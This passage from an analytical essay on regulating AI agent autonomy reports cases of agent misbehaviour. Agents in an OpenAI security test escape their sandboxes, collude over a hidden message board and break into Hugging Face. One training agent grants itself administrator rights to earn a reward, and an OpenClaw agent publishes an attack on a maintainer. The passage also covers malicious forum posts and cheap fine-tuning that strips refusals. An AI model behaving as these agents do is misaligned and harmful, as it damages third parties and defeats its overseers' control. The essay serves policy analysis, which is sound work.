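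*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, users had turned off all requests for approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. In 31, including a few of those 80, the request showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. The reports don't show how many people turned off approval and came to no harm, so they can't be used to measure how much turning it off raises the risk.

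### What happened to review when output doubled

A programmer who stops approving actions can still check the finished code. The company that He and colleagues studied shows what can happen to that check when agents produce much more code. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared code. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

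| Measure | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. If the earlier shares in the table held at the start of 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests then went without human review. By the end, there were 310 for every original 100, and about 99 of the 310 went without it. The number that people commented on rose from 39 of the original 100 to about 65 of the 310, but they could not keep up with the agents.

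The company's figures showed no damage. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI tools and set no limit on spending for them, so other companies may see smaller changes.

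Output barely changed when the chief technology officer announced the target, but it rose as each developer started using AI and then used it more. Management wanted the extra output, but nobody had to tell reviewers to be less thorough, because the volume of code was enough to make them so.

### A setting that people loosen

This case supports the sceptic's step 2. A user can change Claude Code's permissions with a keystroke, and an administrator can set the default for a whole company, without changing the model's weights. It also supports step B, because many users loosened the setting when no rival was forcing them to. A programmer working alone on a hobby project has no competitor but still saves 50 minutes, as Gwern's economic argument would predict. Competition may add to the pressure. Wu and colleagues found that developers who approved code they didn't fully understand also felt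 more pressure to keep up with others, although the correlation was weak (0.21).

Even among users with 750 sessions, more than half of sessions did not use full automatic approval. Developers may make this choice more from habit than from a judgement about risk. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave, while the kind of work explained only 2.1%.

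Later data suggest that permissions have loosened further, though Anthropic used different measures. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. OpenAI's customers were also giving its coding agent longer jobs. In the first half of the year, requests for tasks of eight hours or more rose nearly tenfold while active users rose fivefold, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported by The Next Web.

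Anthropic then made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, starting on 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In this mode, a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October the company announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

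Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, far more than the testers did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Auto mode also makes safety depend on another model, which missed the other 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

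One company thus changed what a very large number of people permit by default. Regulators could target this default, as they could AutoGen's, but it is less clear what they should require. In February, Anthropic advised governments against requiring people to approve every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It suggested asking instead whether people can monitor an agent and intervene.

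Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice. It says that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, and that the mode makes its models for long jobs more practical to use. But the independent surveys support Anthropic's narrower point that people often approve requests without reading them closely.

That is a good argument against requiring approval for every action, but a weak one against requiring it for a few consequential actions. Claude Code's users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of plans, which suggests that they consider larger questions more carefully. If fixed rules picked out 10 of an agent's 200 hourly requests, a user could spend a minute on each and need only 10 minutes an hour, or 50 for five agents. A law that requires human oversight could specify which actions need approval. Inspectors could then plant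 dangerous requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment, to check whether people were still reading what they approved.

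## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Programmers who stop approving an agent's actions can usually still see what it is doing. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a security test, many of them for days. Nobody was approving their actions, and OpenAI had not turned on the software that monitors its models' reasoning. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. The incident is relevant to steps 2 and 3 of the sceptic's argument because it shows whether agents stay within what people meant to permit and, when they don't, how much the setup and the model's weights each contributed.

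### What the agents did

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. The test has 898 tasks, and in most of them an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret code called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents from communicating with one another.

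Some agents got around both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they turned a shared service for installing software into a message board, reached the internet, and used login details that were already public to get into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

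Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. An unreleased research model accounted for roughly 95% of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

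The agents had little to gain from the attack. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating, and most joined the attack to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check their records, so they could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

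OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential details from their report. The investigators took no payment. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. They warn that Sol made errors and that its descriptions of the agents may be too charitable.

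### What people chose and what nobody chose

OpenAI's staff made many of the choices that led to the attack. They switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests so they could measure the models' maximum capabilities. They gave the agents a command line and other tools. Until early July, they also gave them one shared login for the software service. They let some agents reason for far longer than customers' agents can. OpenAI's chronology shows that they let the tests continue after several warnings.

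| Date | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who later handled the security response did not learn of the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents using the board during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy activity brought down the shared service | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July |
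| 8 July | New agents set up another message board and reached the internet | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July |
| 19–20 July | A security alert flagged odd activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected its agents to the attack |

Nobody chose to let agents on separate tasks work together or to make Hugging Face a target. Each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw and a warning that it would fail if it used anything else.

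Persistence is harder to classify. OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, but it had not meant the model to persist with impossible tasks by attacking other companies. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Before the attack, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

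(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI could probably have prevented much of the trouble by removing the impossible tasks, but a test of maximum ability needs tasks that no earlier model has solved, and it is hard to tell which of those are impossible. Giving agents a way to report that a task could not be done would have been easier. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person to what other agents were doing. None did, and some reasoned that there was no user to tell.

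The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on what they came across. The 1,200 agents were less than 12% of the more than 10,000 that OpenAI launched. But of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% joined in. Many had noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One went ahead because its task was impossible and its peers were already doing it, while a few others refused. All but a few of these agents ran on the same weights, so the weights affected how likely such behaviour was but did not determine what each agent would do.

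### The guardrails and the training

In its account of the causes, OpenAI reported that the safeguards on its commercial products would have caught the behaviour. It also reported that it had trained the research model at a time when agents had an unplanned way to communicate.

The finding about safeguards suggests that the setup caused the attack. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise computers outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the scaffold and instructions that customers get. OpenAI also found that a second model reviewing risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Monitors that read the agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. If these results are confirmed, the same weights are far less dangerous in one scaffold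 than in another, which supports the sceptic's step 3.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The classifiers that block hacking would have flagged the assigned ExploitGym tasks as well as the unauthorised attacks, so they would have stopped the whole test. The reasoning monitors are a better example, because OpenAI could have run them without limiting what the models could do. But OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, and its agreement with the outside investigators excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

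A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when a company runs many agents. Suppose 1 agent in 20 would attack outside systems under the test conditions, and 1 in 2,000 would do so with the commercial safeguards. Among 10,000 agents, the expected number of attackers falls from 500 to 5, but the chance that at least one attacks is still above 99%. Five attackers are much easier to catch than 500, but in July a single agent started the main message board.

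The finding about training suggests that the behaviour came from the model's weights. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and began leaving their own. OpenAI later reviewed one of the runs that produced the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were supposed to keep to themselves, had risen sharply.

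Cheating also rose. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the computer, changed the time and received a reward. That reward would have strengthened the agent's tendency to tamper with its environment when it lacked the proper tools.

During repairs in early July, OpenAI replaced the shared service, which erased all the old messages, so the new agents had nothing to copy. Within about a day of the restart, they were communicating again by a different method. This is some further evidence that training had put the tendency into the weights. But the new agents also faced impossible tasks and could use a shared service, so a model trained without the unplanned channel might have done the same.

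Testing this would require running such a model in the same sandbox. Sol's share of the activity in the attack doesn't settle the question without knowing what share of the agents ran on Sol. If it was 5%, Sol was about as likely to join as the research model, and if it was half, Sol was much less likely to. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. So far, only OpenAI has provided evidence about training.

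Both findings can be true, since training can produce a tendency that one scaffold suppresses and another allows. But they point to different remedies. If the setup were the whole cause, OpenAI could fix its sandboxes and keep using the model. Instead, it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, and locked the weights in restricted storage. This may have been just caution, but a company would do the same if it thought the weights might be dangerous in other settings too.

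### Accident, governance failure or rogue system

In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport makes the sceptic's case, arguing that a language model cannot break into anything on its own. He says the scaffold prompted the model for a plan and carried it out, and that systems built for ExploitGym are supposed to get past security. He blames OpenAI's "sloppiness", and cites a Financial Times report that people had warned the company about a possible hacking incident as it raced to catch up with Anthropic.

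Newport wrote before the August reports, which support his point about carelessness but undermine his claim that the agents did what they were built to do, because their instructions ruled out this kind of attack. He also does not discuss the communication between agents. Security writer Bruce Schneier's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, also written before those reports, compares the models to a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. He thinks the model stole the answers because it did not understand how this differed from solving the puzzles. The records show that many agents could state the difference and went ahead anyway, so clearer instructions might not have stopped them.

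Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* disagreed about whether the word "rogue" applied. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected it: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted it in the sense that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not in the sense that the model had developed malicious goals.

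Hobbhahn's version fits the later evidence better. Some agents ended their own runs, or risked failing their tasks, to gather information for the others. One gave up a very large remaining budget after other agents urged it to. An agent pursuing only its assigned task would not do this. This behavior also complicates Soares's argument that a persistent system will treat anyone who tries to stop it as an obstacle. The agents treated the sandbox as an obstacle, but several accepted the end of their own runs when it served the group's purpose.

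*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by IANS, a company that advises security teams, emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. The warnings in late May and on 27 June support this view. Such gaps explain why nobody stopped the agents sooner, but not why the agents were breaking into computers.

By contrast, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents will happen in very complex systems even under flawless management. The essay compares the attack to the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that disabled about 6,000 computers in 1988 and led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team. It recommends similar institutions for AI agents and warns against banning whole categories of experiment.

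Perrow's theory fits the way the causes combined, since impossible tasks, a shared service and long running times might each have done little harm alone. But OpenAI's management had serious flaws, so the attack is poor evidence that it would have happened even under good management. The attack makes a stronger case for emergency teams, because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it and found out only when OpenAI contacted the company four days later.

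### What an off-switch is worth

The Foundation for American Innovation's later commentary, *On the Loose* (2026), accepts the word "rogue" because the agents acted without any person's knowledge or approval. But it also points out that the weights never left OpenAI's computers. As a last resort, somebody could have found the machines and unplugged them.

Stopping the agents' runs did slow the attack. In the early hours of 12 July, many of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack, and activity fell sharply afterwards. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this was probably luck.

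An off-switch does nothing about the harm that occurs before someone uses it:

harm before shutdown = harm per hour × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours to stop)

In under 13 hours on 11 and 12 July, the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The alert that led OpenAI to act came about eight days after the break-in began. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI then stopped the tests quickly, but it did not find and shut down one last version of the model until 29 July.

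On 27 June, staff knew that agents were using an improvised message board and could have stopped the run, but they advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The American congressman Ted Lieu argues for a kill switch in *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*. OpenAI already had the means to stop its agents, so a law that only required a switch would have changed little in July. A law could do more by requiring continuous monitoring and a named person who must act on alerts.

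A switch also works only while people control the machines it depends on. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster that ran virtual computers for its research. This weakens the assurance that the company's ownership of the hardware always lets people intervene, though the agents did not gain access to their own weights.

### Similar breaches at other companies

On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's August report showed that agents had been getting around restrictions since May, and that on 19 July a different research model had used material left from the earlier attacks to regain administrator access to the shared service.

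Brangham and Norris mention similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, a report for the American broadcaster PBS. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that three Anthropic models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest of them in April.

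A misconfigured test is a human error, and the people responsible could have set it up correctly. But when several companies have such incidents within a few months, it is worth asking what else changed. A rough model is

incidents per year = tests × share misconfigured × chance that agents exploit the gap

Suppose a company runs 2,000 tests a year and misconfigures 1% of them, leaving 20 gaps. If its models are too weak to exploit the gaps, there are no incidents, and the staff may never learn of their mistakes. If a newer model exploits one gap in four, the same staff, taking the same care, will have five incidents. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly at Meta, told Scientific American that such tests had been normal for years and that the models had become more capable. On this account, the misconfiguration is a choice, or at least a human mistake, but the rise in incidents comes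 from the models themselves.

Companies can respond by adding barriers that fail independently. If two independent barriers each fail in 1% of tests, both fail in 0.01%, which would leave one gap every five years instead of 20 a year. OpenAI's barriers were not independent, because agents used the same shared service to reach one another and to reach the internet. The calculation also assumes that barriers fail at random, whereas these agents were searching for weaknesses. They found several that the software's makers had not known about, in a sandbox that OpenAI had tested beforehand. "Misconfigured" therefore does not fully describe what went wrong.

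Better isolation costs money and slows research. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, argues in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that competition gives companies little incentive to impose such controls on their own. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack, but it had restarted the July tests only two days after finding that agents had taken over its software service. Regulators could require an outside check before a company resumes testing after such a breach, since the company has a commercial reason to restart quickly and others may suffer much of the damage.

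## Models anyone can download and run as agents

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped using its research model and locked the weights in restricted storage. A company that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the model this way, because other people already have copies. Step 4 of the sceptic's argument, that governments can regulate whatever people supply, is hardest to defend when thousands of strangers each decide what a model may do.

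### What a publisher gives up

A company that sells access to a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send text to those computers. The company can refuse requests, keep records, close an account or withdraw the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machine, where the publisher can't see how they use it.

Whoever downloads a model chooses its scaffold, so an approval step exists only if they want one. They also decide which files, accounts and networks the agent can reach. Further training can change the model's weights, and so change any tendency to refuse dangerous requests or stop to ask questions.

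Further training costs far less than the original training. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, the downloader leaves a table of weights *W* as it is and trains only a correction, made by multiplying two thin tables:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers, while a *B* with 16 columns and an *A* with 16 rows together contain about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Training on a few hundred examples can be enough to remove much of a model's tendency to refuse requests, so the original developer's training no longer determines how the model tends to behave.

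The publisher can still use the licence to forbid, for example, running the model as an unsupervised agent, but it can enforce this only against someone it can identify and sue. A large firm will usually comply because it has money and a reputation to lose, but an anonymous user has much less reason to.

### What OpenClaw's users switched on

OpenClaw is a well-documented case of people giving models wide freedom because they could. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released this free, open-source scaffold in November 2025. It connects a model to a person's files, command line, email and calendar, and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can also start the model on a timer, so the agent may act without receiving a message.

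Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, notes in a *Case Study* (2026) that OpenClaw agents typically rely on closed models such as Claude or GPT. The case therefore shows what people do when they control the scaffold but not the model, whereas with open weights they would control both.

Nobody knows how many people ran OpenClaw. Reuters (2026) reported Steinberger's own figure of 2 million visitors in one week. TechCentral.ie's *OpenClaw creator announces move to OpenAI* (2026) gave an estimate of 2.3 million downloads in a month, but one person can download a program many times. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reported that more than 360,000 people had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub by May, but starring a project only bookmarks it.

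Censys, a company that scans the internet, has a firmer figure of more than 21,000 copies open to the public internet by 31 January, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. That count excludes copies kept private, so the total was probably much higher.

OpenClaw's documentation gives the default settings for running commands on the user's computer, and a stricter alternative:

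```
default     security = "full"    ask = "off"
stricter    security = "deny"    ask = "always"
```

By default, the agent runs commands without asking anyone. The documentation calls this "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about the user experience, and explains that OpenClaw is meant for a single trusted user. IMDA adds that the agent can open any file its user can, unless the user turns on a sandbox.

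OpenClaw's default for network access was stricter than the permissive default for commands that users accepted. Only programs on the same computer could connect to it. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the security company Bitsight found that many users loosened this setting for convenience.

Much of what went wrong was ordinary computer crime. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 security flaws in OpenClaw, over ten of them critical. Users could also install "skills", files of instructions and code that strangers had uploaded to a marketplace. Koi Security, cited by IMDA, counted 341 malicious skills on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. Some carried a program that steals data from Apple computers. These attacks didn't depend on any unwanted tendency in the agents, because owners had given the agents enough access to make them worth attacking.

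In another case, an agent harmed someone who had never installed it. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. In early 2026 he rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent published a 1,100-word attack on him. His account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, includes a statement from the agent's anonymous operator, who had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

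The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The agent's personality came from a text file that contained the line "Don't stand down" and an invitation for the agent to edit the file. The operator did not know when that line was added, so the agent may have written it. Shambaugh, the victim, estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack and a 5% chance that a person wrote it. Nobody has been able to check the operator's account.

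If the operator's account is true, a person chose every permission the agent had, as the sceptic would say, but chose them for self-protection. The agent ran in a sandbox with separate accounts, which protected the operator's data but not Shambaugh. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that none of them saw everything the agent did. Any of those companies could still have closed the operator's account if it had noticed the attack, but no company could have noticed if the agent had run on downloaded weights.

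### How much of Moltbook was autonomous

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and drew attention around the world for its posts about machine consciousness, its manifestos against humanity and a crustacean religion called Crustafarianism. Many readers took these as evidence that agents left to themselves had developed interests of their own.

The security company Wiz soon found that anyone could access the forum's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and the site had no way to check whether an account was run by an agent or by a person with a script. Outsiders could also edit posts that thousands of agents would read.

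Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much of the activity people had prompted. OpenClaw agents checked the forum on a timer, usually every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals. For each account, Li calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Suppose an account's gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The average is 4 hours and the coefficient of variation is about 0.18. Another account, with gaps of 6 minutes, 12 minutes, 42 minutes and 15 hours, has the same average but a coefficient of about 1.6. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by people.

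Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral themes to their first posts. None came from a clearly autonomous account, and those on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts with irregular timing.

These percentages are rough, because an agent could post irregularly if its computer was off, and a person could schedule prompts at regular times. The method also leaves out the 82% of accounts that posted fewer than five times. Li's main check on the method uses a 44-hour shutdown, after which everyone had to log their agents in again. But Li reports the result inconsistently, saying in one place that human-influenced accounts came back first and in another that the agents on timers did.

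Even agents' regular posts may depend heavily on people. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, tone and posting rules, and calls the result "delegated agency". Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents form their own aims, and a sceptic can fairly argue that people supplied most of what looked like autonomy there.

The forum was dangerous anyway. 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts and labelled 18.28% of them harmful. Most of these were merely insulting or manipulative, and the study acknowledges that it may have over-counted manipulation. But 1.48% were explicitly malicious, including attempts to steal passwords and to get agents to run commands. If an agent read 100 posts at random, the chance that it met at least one of these would be

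1 − (1 − 0.0148)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 77%

Many agents would presumably ignore such a post. But an agent with OpenClaw's default settings could follow it without asking anyone, and its owner might never know.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Since most OpenClaw users relied on closed models, the owners of those models kept some influence. On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting customers use its flat-rate plans with OpenClaw. They could still pay for each use, but some faced costs up to 50 times higher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Anthropic was controlling costs rather than autonomy, but a company could restrict access in the same way for safety reasons. Its customers could then switch to an open-weight model, so the company's influence depends on how much worse the open models are.

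The best open-weight models are fairly close to the best closed ones in capability. In May, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI reported that the open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch AI's index of general capability was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July, AISI estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. Some tests may understate the gap, because developers can train their models for published tests.

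If time horizons double about every 131 days, as METR estimated, a model four months behind can handle tasks roughly half as long. That difference matters to a customer choosing a product, but a four-month gap gives a regulator little time. If the leading companies all agreed to withhold some dangerous ability from the public, and the gap stayed the same, people could download a model with that ability within about half a year.

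Open weights also bear on the fear that an agent might copy itself to escape control. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that agents running on two open-weight models made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The researchers had told the agents to do so and given them a computer that already held the weights and could run them. Outside a laboratory, an agent would still have to pay for computers and get past identity checks, but it would not need to steal its own weights if they were already on a public website.

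### A thousand holders

Suppose 1,000 people hold a model and each independently has a 99.9% chance of withholding autonomy from it. The chance that all of them do so is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Although each holder is very reliable, at least one will probably let the model act without restrictions. For a 99% chance that every holder restrains the model, each would have to be about 99.999% reliable, which no law achieves.

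On average, though, only one of the 1,000 holders would grant autonomy. If the likely harm is a deleted database or a nasty blog post, a law that cuts careless holders from 100 to one prevents about 99% of the damage. Society tolerates a few unlicensed drivers because licensing likewise prevents most of the harm.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued invention will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies become far better at policing individuals and cooperating globally. One of his examples is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from simple materials. In such a world, 99.9% compliance with the rules would not be enough, because even one violation could be catastrophic.

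A single holder matters when the harm is very large, it falls on other people, and nobody can stop or reverse it in time. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh met only the second of these conditions. The attack on Hugging Face was more serious, but it involved about 700 agents and computing power that few private individuals could afford, and Hugging Face locked the agents out within days. No public case of an open-weight agent has met all three conditions so far. AISI's tests are a reason to keep checking, because newer models completed long attacks on a simulated company network.

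### What regulators can still reach

Sceptics' first reply to the argument from large numbers is that the hardware is too expensive for most people to buy. To run a model with a trillion parameters at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all of it in fast memory. At one byte per parameter and 80 gigabytes per chip, that takes 13 specialised chips. If each costs $25,000, the chips alone cost $325,000. Most people would have to rent them, and governments can require the companies that rent out computers to identify their customers and cut off those whose agents attack others.

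This means far fewer people can run the largest models than can download them. It helps less with small models, which run on a good personal computer, or with cloud companies in countries that have no such rule. Users can also compress a model. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the number of chips needed from 13 to seven, though it usually lowers quality.

Sceptics can also point out that most people keep the default settings, as Cihon and colleagues found with AutoGen. This undermines the assumption that 1,000 holders make 1,000 independent decisions. If they all use one of ten scaffolds and never change the settings, only the ten developers' decisions matter. If each developer has a 0.999 chance of being cautious, the chance that all ten are is 0.999¹⁰, or 99%. A regulator could do a lot of good by persuading those ten developers to ship safer settings.

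OpenClaw supports this reply in part. One project gave a very large number of agents permission to run commands, and it could have chosen to withhold that permission. OpenClaw has since published plans for better protections, including limits on which files an agent can reach. But Bitsight's finding about network access shows that many people change a safe default when it gets in their way, and anyone who wants to cause harm will change it too.

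Another reply is that defenders have the same models. A software company can run an open-weight model on its own code and fix the flaws before an attacker finds them. A hospital can run one on its own computers and avoid a problem IMDA found with OpenClaw, which may send private files to an outside model provider without the user realising. A ban on open weights would remove these benefits.

They are greatest when defenders can act on what they learn. OpenClaw's developers had released more than 100 updates by late April, but an update protects only those who install it, and an attacker needs to find just one computer that someone forgot to update. Software updates also could not have protected Shambaugh's reputation.

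The last reply is that if only a few companies may hold the most capable models, they decide who can use them, at what price and for what purposes. OpenClaw's users experienced this when Anthropic changed its plans. Concentrating control also does not guarantee that companies will be careful, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models whose weights OpenAI had never published. Bostrom's own remedies carry a similar risk, because a government able to stop every dangerous individual could also suppress its critics.

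This is a strong objection to banning open weights in general. It is weaker against delaying a particular model's release while outsiders test it, since everyone would still get the model a few months later and defenders would have time to repair their systems. The case for delay should depend on how much harm one user could do with the model. If the worst it can do is wipe its owner's files or insult a programmer, liability and better defaults are probably enough. If tests showed that one person with rented chips could use it to shut down hospitals, the government would need to act before publication, while it still had only one company to deal with.

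## Laws on automated driving and on AI agents

Step 4 of the sceptic's argument is that governments can regulate autonomy as they regulate other tools. Road traffic is a good test of this because the law already limits how much a car may do without its driver, and California has withdrawn permission for driverless operation from a company whose car injured someone. Rules for AI agents are newer, and the European Union, California and Singapore have each taken a different approach.

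### How much a car may do alone

Engineers and lawmakers describe automated driving using six levels from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a recommended practice from the engineering standards body SAE International. At level 0, a person does all the driving. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, but the person still has to watch the road. A level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions but can require the person to take over. A level 4 car never requires this within its limits, which might be one city in good weather, and a level 5 car would have no such limits.

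The levels describe the role designers gave the person, whatever the person does in practice. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The level also depends on which feature is switched on, so one car can be at level 2 in a town and level 3 on a motorway. Like Feng and colleagues' five levels for agents, these levels measure how much the system is permitted to do.

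A UN regulation on automated lane keeping was the first binding international rule on level 3, according to Future Transport-News. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. The system it covers steers and controls the car's speed for long periods without input from the driver. Under the 2023 version, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the driver has to switch the system on deliberately, and it may start only if seven conditions hold:

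```
may_start = driver is seated and belted
        and driver is available to take over
        and no relevant fault is present
        and the data recorder works
        and road and weather conditions are suitable
        and the self-check succeeds
        and the road bans pedestrians and cyclists
            and has a barrier between directions
```

If one of these stops being true, the car must normally demand that the driver take over. The demand must intensify within four seconds. If the driver hasn't responded after at least ten seconds, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing gently to a stop with its hazard lights on. A car that kept to 130 km/h for those ten seconds would travel about 360 metres, and would need about another 160 metres to stop if it braked at the normal limit of 4 m/s².

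The regulation requires the car to check that the driver is available, rather than rely on the driver's promise to stay alert. The car must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must demand that the driver take over.

Cars also have to meet a minimum standard of ability. If another vehicle cuts in at a steady, slower speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid hitting it whenever

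time to collision > *v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where *v* is the difference between the two speeds in metres per second and the time is in seconds. If the automated car is 10 m/s faster, the right-hand side is about 1.18 seconds, so it must avoid a vehicle that cuts in more than about 12 metres ahead.

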